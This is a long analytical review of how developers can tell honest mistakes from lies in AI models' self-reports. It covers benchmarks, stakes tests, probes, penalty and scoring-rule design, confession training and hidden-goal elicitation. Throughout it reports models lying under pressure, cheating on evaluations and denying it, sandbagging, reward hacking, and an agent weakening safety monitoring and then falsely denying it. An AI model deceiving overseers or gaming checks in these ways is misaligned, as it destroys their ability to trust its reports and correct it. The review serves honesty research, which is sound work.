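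Counting how many errors favour the model can mislead the receiver, though. Suppose a model has 90 of the 100 faults on a list, and its evidence about each fault is right 80% of the time. If it answers honestly, it will wrongly deny 18 faults and wrongly admit two, so nine-tenths of its errors make it look better than it is. The receiver should instead compare the model's error rate on faults it has with its error rate on faults it lacks. Here, both rates are 20%, which doesn't suggest a lie.

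Even a real difference between the two rates doesn't prove dishonesty. Santos-Pinto's overconfident workers make errors in their own favour but believe what they say. The flattering shift that Blandfort and Pawar measured is in the direction we would expect from a liar, but it would also result from a false belief or from a model stating its policy instead of a frequency.

The receiver also has to know what the sender wants. A model that wants the developer to release it has a reason to hide faults, while one that wants to avoid dangerous work may have a reason to invent them. If the receiver guesses the wrong motive, he will mistake self-serving errors for honest ones.

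A sender might lie against its apparent interests to pass this test. *The Confidence Game* (2026) examines a similar possibility in a model where AI agents, some honest and some strategic, report how confident they are in a task. A strategic agent might report low confidence in an easy task, but this benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence in easy tasks, so the user can treat low reports this way only if at least half of the agents are strategic. If most agents are honest, the user can therefore rule out this kind of lie. The result covers one type of report in one model, and it doesn't exclude the false admissions in Morris's setting, where a sender gives up something now to be believed later.

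### Does the answer change with the stakes?

An honest sender's answer depends on its evidence, so it should stay the same when the receiver changes only the consequences of the answer. A developer could ask a model whether it misuses tools and vary what he does with the answer. In the first version, he will release the model if it denies misuse. In the second, he will release it if it admits misuse, because that helps him correct the fault. In the third, he uses the answer only to check whether the question is clear. If a model with a preference for release admits misuse more often in the second version, its answers depend on more than its evidence.

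The receiver can also rule out ignorance by supplying the evidence himself. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) does something similar with models that describe images. It states a payoff for distorting a report, then compares the models' reports when the same scene is presented as an image, as text, and as both. A model is much less likely to misread a plain description than an image, so a false report about the description is more likely to be deliberate.

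For self-reports, the developer could tell a model its own measured rate of misuse and then ask it for that rate in a situation where a low figure would help it. If the model reported a lower rate than it had been told, lack of evidence could not be the reason. But the experiment would measure only the model's honesty, and the developer would still have to find out how much the model knows about itself without being told.

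The stakes can also affect honest answers. A sender may think harder when more depends on the answer. Its answers should then become more accurate, whether or not they become more flattering. An AI model may treat a stated payoff as a hint about the answer the user wants to hear. It would then change its answer to comply with the user, without wanting the reward. A sender who lies at every level of stakes will pass the test, because its answers never change.

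The comparison is even weaker if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model with a certain fault admits it in 60% of conversations when it thinks nothing depends on its answer, and in 30% when it thinks its release depends on it. If the test convinces the model in both cases, the difference will be 30 percentage points. But if the model suspects in nine out of ten low-stakes conversations that its answer matters, it will admit the fault in 33% of them, and the difference will shrink to 3 points. The developer would then need about 100 times as many conversations to detect the difference equally reliably.

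The model may also admit the fault in both versions because it suspects that the high-stakes version is a test of honesty. It could still lie if it believed the stakes were real. A developer can therefore trust a null result only if he has some evidence that the model believed what he told it about the stakes.

### Does the sender contradict itself?

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants others to believe. So to identify lies, a receiver needs to know what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats what a model says consistently when nobody is pressuring it as the model's belief.

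MASK contains 1,500 examples, most of them about facts such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In each example, one prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask for the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts the researchers add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, even when the belief is mistaken, so a false statement that matches a false belief counts as honest.

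This separates a model's knowledge from its honesty. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to have fewer false beliefs but to contradict their own beliefs more often.

Later results are more mixed. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on 500 of the examples, lists honesty scores from 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, adds figures for three models from 2026. The table shows how often some of these models lied.

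| Model | Cases counted as lies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% | Ren and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 45% | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | Ren and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | Scale Labs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 44% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 12% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 5% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
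| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

Newer models are not always more honest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a 2026 preview of a replication, describes tests of seven newer models. Most fit the old pattern or did worse, but two were much more honest than expected from their computing power. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

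One weakness of the test is that some MASK prompts openly ask for a false statement. According to Scale Labs, about half of the disinformation prompts do this, as do 15% to 25% of the prompts in the other categories. A model that writes a false press release on request may mislead its readers, but it isn't hiding anything from the person who asked. A developer who wants to know whether a model would deceive him about itself should give these cases little weight.

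MASK's scoring also favours models with fewer clear beliefs, because it doesn't count a statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief to contradict. Suppose two models each lie in 40% of the cases where they have a clear belief. If one has a clear belief in 90% of all cases and the other in 60%, their honesty scores will be 64% and 76%. Evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of the responses on the leaderboard.

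A model with no stable view of its own dispositions could get a perfect score on a MASK-style test of its self-reports. So could a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure, whether from ignorance or because it always lies. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests for withheld knowledge, less exposed ways of asking mostly failed to produce more accurate answers, so there was usually no such answer to contradict the models' denials. A contradiction between a model's answers is good evidence that it is not simply reporting its belief, but agreement may only mean that the receiver has not found a situation in which the model would answer differently.

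Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. They asked after it had answered under pressure, in a follow-up meant to remove that pressure, for example by releasing it from its assigned role. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. These self-reports can be checked and were fairly accurate, but the model could produce them by comparing its earlier statement, which it could still see, with its information about the world. It didn't need any information about its own tendencies, so the result is little evidence of whether it could predict its next lie.

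An automated judge also interprets each answer, and it can make mistakes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the judge's 86.4% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore not be real.

### Does internal evidence contradict the statement?

When the sender is an AI model, the receiver can look for evidence in the model's internal states. Earlier studies found that reasoning models sometimes represent internally that a problem has no solution without stating this in their output. If a model similarly represented that it was likely to misuse a tool but reported that it was not, the false report would probably not be an honest mistake.

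One experiment in the MASK study suggests that lying leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Ren and colleagues recorded this activity in two small Llama 2 models, first telling each model to be honest and then telling it to be dishonest, and compared the results. They then trained each model to shift its activity in the honest direction. Honesty scores rose by 6.6 percentage points in the smaller model and 13.1 in the larger one. Simply telling the models to be honest raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. The internal difference is clearly related to lying, but it may represent the instruction to be honest rather than the model's knowledge that a statement is false.

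Anyone who builds a lie detector from such traces has to calibrate it on statements already known to be lies or honest errors. Researchers can easily produce lies by telling a model to lie, but a detector trained on these may pick up obedience to the instruction and could then miss lies that the model tells without being instructed. Honest errors about dispositions are harder to collect, because researchers must already be able to tell them from lies, which is the detector's purpose.

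How useful a detector is also depends on how common lies are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest errors. If half of all false reports are lies, a flagged report has an 89% chance of being a lie. If only one false report in 20 is a lie, that chance falls to 30%, and a receiver who treated every flagged report as a lie would be wrong about 70% of the time.

Failing to find a trace of knowledge inside a model is weaker evidence than finding one that contradicts its statement. If a model's rate of misbehaviour isn't represented anywhere inside it while it answers, as Blandfort and Pawar suspect, a search will find nothing to contradict a false denial. That result would favour an honest error only if the method would have found the knowledge had it been there. The developer could check this by training the model to know its own rate, telling the model to deny it, and testing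 whether the method detects the knowledge.

Before answering, many models also write out their reasoning, which developers can read. If a model concludes there that it would use the forbidden tool and then denies it, the reasoning shows that the false report was deliberate. But the absence of such a conclusion is only limited evidence of an honest mistake, because a model may be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its extended thinking, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

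### Senders who believe their own false reports

Self-deception is a third source of false reports, alongside honest error and lying. A self-deceived sender has a reason to want a flattering report believed, and that reason changes what it believes about itself before it reports anything. Its errors favour it, as a liar's do, but it believes what it reports.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested this idea in two experiments with 688 people in total. Everyone first did a demanding cognitive task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short conversation, that they had done better than other people. Before these conversations, the researchers privately asked all participants how well they thought they had done. Those who knew they could earn money were more overconfident than the rest. The people they would later try to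 convince did not see these answers, so participants could not gain by lying in them.

The researchers also gave participants noisy feedback, which made some more confident than others by chance. The more confident participants were more persuasive in the conversations. So believing one's own exaggerations can help when listeners respond to confidence. Squintani's result that overconfidence never benefits the sender in equilibrium doesn't cover this case, because in his model the receiver can't tell a sincere claim from a fraudulent one.

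The four tests give mixed results for self-deception. The table shows what we should expect from each kind of sender if a test works as intended.

| Test | Noisy evidence | Fixed false belief | Self-deception | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors favour the sender | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Answer changes with the stakes | No | No | Yes, if the stakes come before the belief | Usually |
| Contradicts what it says when nothing hangs on it | No | No | No | Usually |
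| Internal evidence contradicts it | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The first two tests could lead a receiver to mistake self-deception for lying, and the third could make it look like an ordinary false belief. The overconfident participants in the experiment gave inflated answers even in private, so private questions would not have exposed them. Only the comparison with people who had never heard about the money revealed the effect. A receiver who suspects self-deception should therefore try to find out how the sender sees itself before the sender learns what the report is for.

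Self-deception also complicates the earlier distinction between honest errors and strategic misreports, which depended only on whether a report matched the sender's private evidence. A self-deceived sender faithfully reports a belief that has moved away from that evidence. The participants had all done the same task, and knowing about the money gave them no evidence of how well they had done it. Better evidence may help such a sender less than it would help one who is merely ignorant, because the motive can distort the new evidence as well.

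Training could have a similar effect on AI models. If developers reward a model for describing itself favourably, it may learn to do so everywhere, even when its answer has no consequences. The stakes test would then show no change, because the reward came earlier, during training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 often raises this possibility in interviews about its own circumstances, saying that it may answer positively only because of its training. We don't know whether such a model has a false belief about itself or has only learned what to say. The comparison with human self-deception is useful mainly as a warning that a reward can produce consistent, apparently sincere answers.

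### An agent's false denial

These distinctions are hard to apply to a single event, such as when an AI agent takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken its developer's safety monitoring and then falsely denies having done so.

The denial favours the agent, but one error doesn't establish a pattern. The agent may have good evidence about whether the denial is true, because it concerns a past action rather than a predicted disposition. But the agent may have lost track of its earlier actions, or not regard what it did as weakening the monitoring, and in either case the denial could be an honest error. The agent may also know that the denial is false and make it to avoid the consequences.

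A developer who could replay such an episode might be able to separate some of these explanations. In some runs, he could show the agent a log of its actions and lead it to believe that the person asking had not seen the log. If the agent stopped denying what it had done, it had probably not known before, since a liar would have had no new reason to confess. If the agent kept denying it, he could ask again in a setting where nothing depended on the answer. If the agent stopped only then, that would suggest it had been lying, provided it did not suspect that both settings were tests.

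## Setting rewards and penalties when mistakes and lies look alike

Developers can test whether a false report was a lie only after the model has made it, but they have to decide beforehand how to respond to false reports. If they punish every false denial alike, an honest model that is unsure whether it has a fault may stay silent or admit to faults it probably doesn't have. If they excuse honest mistakes, liars can claim to have been mistaken, and models have a reason not to examine themselves.

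Many AI models report their own misconduct poorly. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated. When asked about it afterwards, they said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive, so a penalty meant for liars might fall mostly on models that were not lying.

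### How large a penalty keeps reports honest

Suppose that one model in ten has a harmful disposition, and that a safe model's evidence wrongly suggests harm 5% of the time. A model that admits to the disposition loses 1 unit of utility, perhaps because the developer delays its release. The developer catches half of all false denials, and the model loses $L$ for each one caught, whether it was a mistake or a lie.

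A model that believes it has a probability $p$ of being harmful expects to lose $pL/2$ by denying it, where $L$ is the penalty, so it admits only if $L > 2/p$. With a hit rate of 0.3, a model whose evidence suggests harm has a 40% chance of being harmful and admits if $L$ is above 5. A model whose evidence suggests safety still has a 7.6% chance of being harmful, and it denies only if $L$ is below about 26. Models therefore report their evidence truthfully only if the penalty is between 5 and about 26, since they all deny being harmful when it is lower and all admit it when it is higher.

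| Hit rate | Chance of harm if the evidence suggests harm | Chance of harm if it suggests safety | Penalties that produce truthful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no self-knowledge) | 10% | 10% | None |
| 0.3 | 40% | 7.6% | 5 to 26 |
| 0.9 | 67% | 1.2% | 3 to 173 |

Poor self-knowledge narrows the range from both ends. A developer who doesn't know the hit rate could choose a penalty of 10, which works for both 0.3 and 0.9. But if only one model in a hundred were harmful, the range for a hit rate of 0.3 would be 35 to 271. The range for the more common fault is 5 to 26, so no single penalty works for both. Overconfident models cause the same difficulty. A model that believes the fault is ten times rarer than it is won't admit to it unless the penalty is at least 35. A penalty that high makes every model with the same hit rate and an accurate belief about how common the fault is admit to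 it, whatever its evidence suggests.

Now suppose a model can also say "I don't know" and lose 0.5. No model will then admit to being harmful, because it would lose more by doing so. If the hit rate is 0.3 and the penalty is between 2.5 and 13, only models whose evidence suggests harm will say "I don't know", so the developer can treat it as an admission. If the penalty is above 13, every model says it, and the developer learns nothing.

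Rewards in AI training can have a similar range. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward of $b$, even if the function had a bug, because ordinary tests can miss bugs. Answering "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model gave an input on which the function failed. If a model finds such an input with probability $p$, an honest answer about a buggy function earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$. Honesty should therefore survive if $pr/b$ is above 1.

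In all seven of Bottman and Oblomkov's conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing. But too large a reward for finding bugs also caused errors. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised correct functions about as often as before training, but at 3 they recognised only 45% and 52% of them. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that these errors would begin to increase near 2.2. For a model that can find a failing input 73.5% of the time, $r$ should therefore be between about 1.4 and 3 times $b$.

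A similar experiment with logic problems compared a reward that depended on real checks with random payments that had the same initial average. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs with real checks, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as the models got better at the task. It collapsed in all four runs with random payments. In one set of these problems, a probe of the models' internal activity could still find the right answer after honesty had collapsed, so the models had learned to bluff without losing the knowledge they needed to answer honestly.

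### Why a sender may prefer not to know

The rules for false denials also affect whether a sender benefits from learning about itself. The table shows what an honest sender expects to lose in the example with a 10% chance of harm, if learning is free. In the last row, the developer penalises only the denials flagged by the imperfect lie test from the previous section, which flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest errors.

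| Rule for false denials that the developer catches | No self-knowledge | Hit rate 0.3 | Hit rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one costs 15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Honest errors cost nothing | 0 | 0.075 | 0.135 |
| Those that the test flags cost 100 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.185 |

If honest errors go unpunished, a sender does best to learn nothing about itself. It can then deny everything in good faith, whereas a sender with evidence sometimes has to make a damaging admission. Earlier we saw that a sender who pays for its information may choose to learn less, but here even free information makes the sender worse off.

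The imperfect test avoids rewarding ignorance if the penalty is large enough. With a hit rate of 0.3, the range of penalties that produce truthful reports widens from 5–26 to about 6–264, because honest senders are rarely penalised. But self-knowledge benefits the sender only if the penalty is above 50. A developer with such a test should therefore punish rarely and heavily, since a penalty of 15, for example, would produce truthful reports but still reward a sender for staying ignorant.

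A sender may also persuade itself to disbelieve something it knows. *Trilemma* (2026) looks for agents that first object that a claim would be dishonest and then reason their way into believing it. They would escape a rule that punishes only conscious lies, and training models under such a rule might teach them to reason this way.

### An insurance law that grades fault

UK insurance law penalises false statements according to fault. Insurance applicants don't know everything about themselves and may, for example, have an undiagnosed illness. They once had a duty to disclose every material fact. The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation, as the law firm CMS explains in *Consumer Insurance Act 2012* (2023). The Act came into force in April 2013, according to the Law Commission's *Consumer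 Insurance Law*.

An insurer has a remedy only if the consumer failed to take reasonable care and the insurer would have refused the contract or offered different terms had it known the truth. The remedy then depends on the consumer's fault, according to the Act and a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

| What the consumer did | What the insurer may do |
|---|---|
| Took reasonable care but was wrong | Nothing |
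| Was careless | Cancel the policy and return the premium if it would have refused cover, or apply the terms it would have offered |
| Misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly | Cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium, unless keeping it would be unfair |

A statement is reckless if the consumer cared neither whether it was true nor whether it mattered to the insurer. The law treats this as severely as a lie, so it does not excuse a person who avoids finding out the truth. The penalty for carelessness is much lighter. If an insurer would have excluded flood damage, a careless consumer who failed to mention an earlier flood ends up with the policy she would have had if she had mentioned it. If nobody discovers the omission, she has better cover than she should. The remedy for carelessness therefore does little to encourage people to find out the truth.

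The insurer has to prove that a misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless, but two presumptions help it. Unless someone shows otherwise, the consumer is presumed to have known what a reasonable consumer would know, and to have known that a matter was relevant if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it. The insurer may still struggle to prove its case, as in the first case under the Act, a 2017 Scottish decision described in Insurance Law Monthly's *Consumer insurance*. The buyer had answered questions on a comparison site before being sent to the insurer's own page, which caused serious problems of proof.

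A developer could judge a model's answers by what the model could reasonably know about itself. Most models can't predict their own rates of misbehaviour better than an outsider can, so a reasonable model would say that it doesn't know its rate. A confident denial would then be careless, even if the model didn't intend to deceive. Like an insurer, the developer would also have to ask clear questions, so that the model doesn't state its policy when the developer wants to know how often it misbehaves.

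Letting an AI model decide who was at fault is risky. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models a verified record and asked whether another party had reported honestly. The models recognised honest reporters much less often than liars. Qwen 32B was right about honest reporters in 84.4% of cases, although it made no mistakes when the text stated the answer. A developer who relied on such a judge would punish some honest senders, which would again give senders a reason to admit to things they had not done.

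### Costs of lying and inflated claims

A penalty can also depend on how far a claim is from the truth. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a penalty to the model of the worker who wants a slightly harder project than her manager would give her. Without the penalty, she could only say "low" or "high". For example, a worker of ability $t$ who claims ability $m$ could face a penalty of $k(m-t)^2$.

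The worker still exaggerates, because her manager expects it. If she told the truth, he would conclude that she was less able than she is. Over most of the scale, claims rise in step with ability. Exaggerating a little more than $u$ then gains the worker $2b$ per unit and costs her $2ku$, so she settles on

$$u = \frac{b}{k}$$

If $b$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 1, most workers overstate their ability by about 0.1, and the least able exaggerate by less. The manager subtracts the exaggeration and learns the true ability of workers below about 0.86. Workers above that level all claim to be at the top, because the scale has no room for the exaggeration that would tell them apart. The manager's average squared error is only about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when workers could exaggerate without consequence. If $k$ is 0.1, he learns the true ability only of workers below about 0.32, and the error is about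 0.013.

Kartik proves that no penalty, however large, separates all types on a scale with a maximum. Exaggeration also wastes the worker's effort, because it deceives no one. A worker who refused to exaggerate would do worse, since her manager would discount her claim like everyone else's. If developers routinely corrected models' self-reports for flattery, an honest model would have the same problem.

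Kartik's workers know their own ability. If a worker has only noisy evidence about hers, her expected penalty has two parts, like the receiver's expected loss in the first section. One depends on how far her claim is from her expected ability. The other, $k\,\mathrm{Var}(t \mid e)$, is the same whatever she claims, so it penalizes ignorance. With $k=1$, this second part is 0.083 for a worker who knows nothing about her ability and 0.005 for one who knows which quarter of the scale she is in. A worker therefore has a reason to learn more about her ability, but also a reason to make no claim if she is allowed to.

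Whether a sender is penalised for an honest mistake depends on where the cost of lying comes from. Kartik mentions audits, the effort of falsifying information and an aversion to lying. Audits punish honest mistakes along with lies. An aversion to lying affects only senders who say something they don't believe, so it makes them more honest but gives them no reason to learn more about themselves.

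### Paying for accurate probabilities

Instead of a yes or no, the receiver can ask for a probability and reward its accuracy with a scoring rule. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives the example of the quadratic rule, which dates from 1950. A report of $y$ earns $1-(y-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the sender believes that the probability is $p$, the expected score is

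$$1-(y-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The best report is $y=p$, whatever the receiver knows about the sender. In the earlier example, a model with a hit rate of 0.3 would report either 40% or 7.6%, depending on its evidence. The developer no longer has to find the right range of penalties or decide whether an error was honest. He still has to learn the truth in some cases, and he must choose them so that the model can't predict which ones.

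The rule also rewards self-knowledge through its last term. An honest model loses 0.090 points on average if it has no self-knowledge, 0.083 with a hit rate of 0.3, and 0.040 with a hit rate of 0.9. But the incentive to report a rare fault is weak. A model that always reports a zero chance of being harmful loses 0.100, only 0.010 more than one that honestly reports the 10% base rate.

Such small differences matter if the sender has a stake in the receiver's decision. Suppose the developer releases a model if it reports a risk below 20%, and being released is worth $B$ to the model. A model that believes its risk is 40% loses only 0.04 points by reporting just under 20%. If each point is worth $K$, it lies whenever $B$ is more than $0.04K$.

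In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she benefits if he chooses the hall. The mayor can remove her motive to lie by paying her the same benefit if he chooses the park, in addition to her score, but he has to know how much the hall is worth to her. If he misjudges this by $\delta$, a quadratic rule leaves her a reason to lie only if her true belief is within $\sqrt{\delta/K}$ of the probability at which he changes his decision. Boutilier suggests making the rule more sensitive near that point. A developer would find this hard to apply, since he doesn't know what release is worth to a model, if it is worth anything.

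Scoring rules can also fail if the sender can influence what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes it can't, as McCarthy did explicitly in 1956. But predictions about oneself often affect the outcome. Suppose a developer adds safeguards in proportion to the misuse a model predicts, so that a prediction of $y$ leads to a misuse rate of $0.4-0.3y$. Only a prediction of 31% would be accurate, but the quadratic rule gives the best expected score to a prediction of 34%, which leads to a rate of 30%. Overstating the risk brings more safeguards, which lower the rate and make the outcome easier to predict.

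Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is a general problem. For yes-or-no outcomes, the receiver can design a rule that makes the best report almost accurate if the sender's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) adds audits to penalize lying and finds that strictly proper rules still fail in two classes of models.

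A model with full control over its behaviour could get a perfect score by predicting that it will always misuse a tool and then doing so. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in models trained to answer questions and state their confidence. If the quadratic rule is the only reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average by answering honestly and reporting 60% confidence, but almost nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting a confidence near zero.

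Adding 1 point for a correct answer solves the problem, because the expected reward becomes $p^2$, which always rises with the chance of being right. But if calibration counts four times as much as correctness, a model with less than a 75% chance of being right does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained on them leaned more towards underconfidence than models trained on other rewards.

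These rewards can improve both honesty and self-knowledge, but a better score doesn't show which improved. The models might already have known how uncertain they were and become more willing to say so, or they might have become better at judging their uncertainty. Learning to report confidence in their answers also may not help them predict their own misconduct.

### Rewarding the confession separately from the task

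Another approach is to remove the penalty for admitting a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second report, called a "confession", after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the answer's reward. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

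In the penalty example, if admitting made senders no worse off, everyone would admit, however small the penalty for a false denial. OpenAI avoids this by also rewarding accurate statements that the model followed its instructions.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, including those without a violation. The model would therefore have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth. To calculate the share of violations the model confessed, a receiver also needs to know how often it misbehaved.

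Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessions work because an honest confession is usually easier to defend than a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. Even if a false confession would also succeed half the time, the model would do better to confess honestly as long as the grader accepted honest confessions more than half the time. This should usually be possible, since the model only has to point to what it did.

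In an experiment that supports this argument, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of a set length, but used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence, even when the number was wrong. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After it, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to admit that it had failed to follow an instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. The model may have become more candid, or it may have got better at judging what it had done. The remaining failures point to limited self-knowledge, because they mostly happen when the model is confused about the instructions or hasn't noticed its mistake.

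Results were worse on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to avoid a consequence such as not being deployed. In most of the new failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the consequence. Barak and colleagues have yet to test whether a model's confessions about its own answers are more accurate than its confessions about another model's. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the model has special access to its own reasons or is simply a good judge of text. Confessions concern answers the model has already given, so they don't show that it could predict its behaviour in a new situation.

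A model may also be honest only where it believes honesty is rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) quotes a model's reasoning that it should break a promise because its training favoured a different behaviour. If developers began using confessions to decide which answers to penalise, models would again have an incentive to hide misconduct.

### Teaching models to report hidden objectives

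Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted the mistake when asked. In the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it. The researchers then gave the model a goal, such as sharing a user's location, told it to keep the goal secret, and questioned it after it had worked on a task.

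The original model never admitted to having a hidden goal. The trained model almost always did, and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Training raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals admitted with the share of admissions that were true, from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of the goal, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent goal to mention as a cover story made no difference in three of the four tasks.

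This improved the model's honesty rather than its self-knowledge, because the hidden goal was in its instructions, which it could read throughout. Li and colleagues point out that a model might learn a goal in training without being able to describe it, in which case their method might not help. Training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. Since the developer's instructions also told it to keep the goal secret, some of its confessions may reflect weaker obedience.

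Li and colleagues also tested whether an admission should match the truth or the model's belief. They chose difficult questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to say which answers were true, it mostly did not learn to admit hidden goals. When they trained it to say which answers it believed, much of the effect returned. A developer who rewards only reports that turn out to be true may therefore fail to teach honesty about things the model misjudges.

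*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter in a small add-on that is off during the model's normal work, so the training doesn't affect the model's ordinary behaviour. This makes it easier to see what the training has changed, but the reporter can still reveal only what the model knows about itself. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* teaches agents to send a visible signal when they are acting deceptively.

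Another add-on does seem to help models report what they have learned in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained one add-on that made each version describe its own habit. Unlike training a model on its own behavioural record, this method is meant to work on new versions that the developer has not measured.

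They tested the add-on on 56 models that other researchers had given harmful habits and trained not to confess. Given ten guesses per attempt, an AI investigator using the add-on identified the habit in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Another model had a habit of exploiting many flaws in its reward system. With the add-on, it described 16 of its 52 behaviours instead of two, but it never mentioned that its aim was to get high reward scores.

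The add-on may improve honesty in models trained to hide their habits, but this can't fully explain its effect, because models without such training also rarely described their habits correctly. In one test, they did so less than 10% of the time without the add-on, while a model with 14 billion parameters did so 77.3% of the time with it. Very small add-ons also worked fairly well, so Shenoy and colleagues think that the information was already in the models and the add-on only helped them express it. In terms of hit rates, the add-on makes more of the model's evidence available for its reports. They don't claim that it makes models introspect in the strict sense, which would require information that an outsider could not get from the training data.

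The add-on also makes models confess to habits they don't have. Two models that deliberately underperformed mentioned doing so in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other harmful habits. A receiver who initially saw a 10% chance that a model was underperforming should therefore raise that estimate only to about 19% after one such response. Adding harmless versions to the training set reduced correct descriptions of harmful habits from 40.5% to 25.6%, so the add-on may partly learn how common harmful habits are in its training set and guess accordingly. Some of the problem may also come from the base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Cooney and colleagues found confessing to traits it hadn't been trained to have.

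A detailed confession is not necessarily more reliable than a vague one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that confessed to specific, alarming goals even though nobody had given it a harmful habit. The goals it confessed to depended largely on the question. Developers who reward confessions should therefore include models without the fault in both training and testing, and reward them for correctly denying it.
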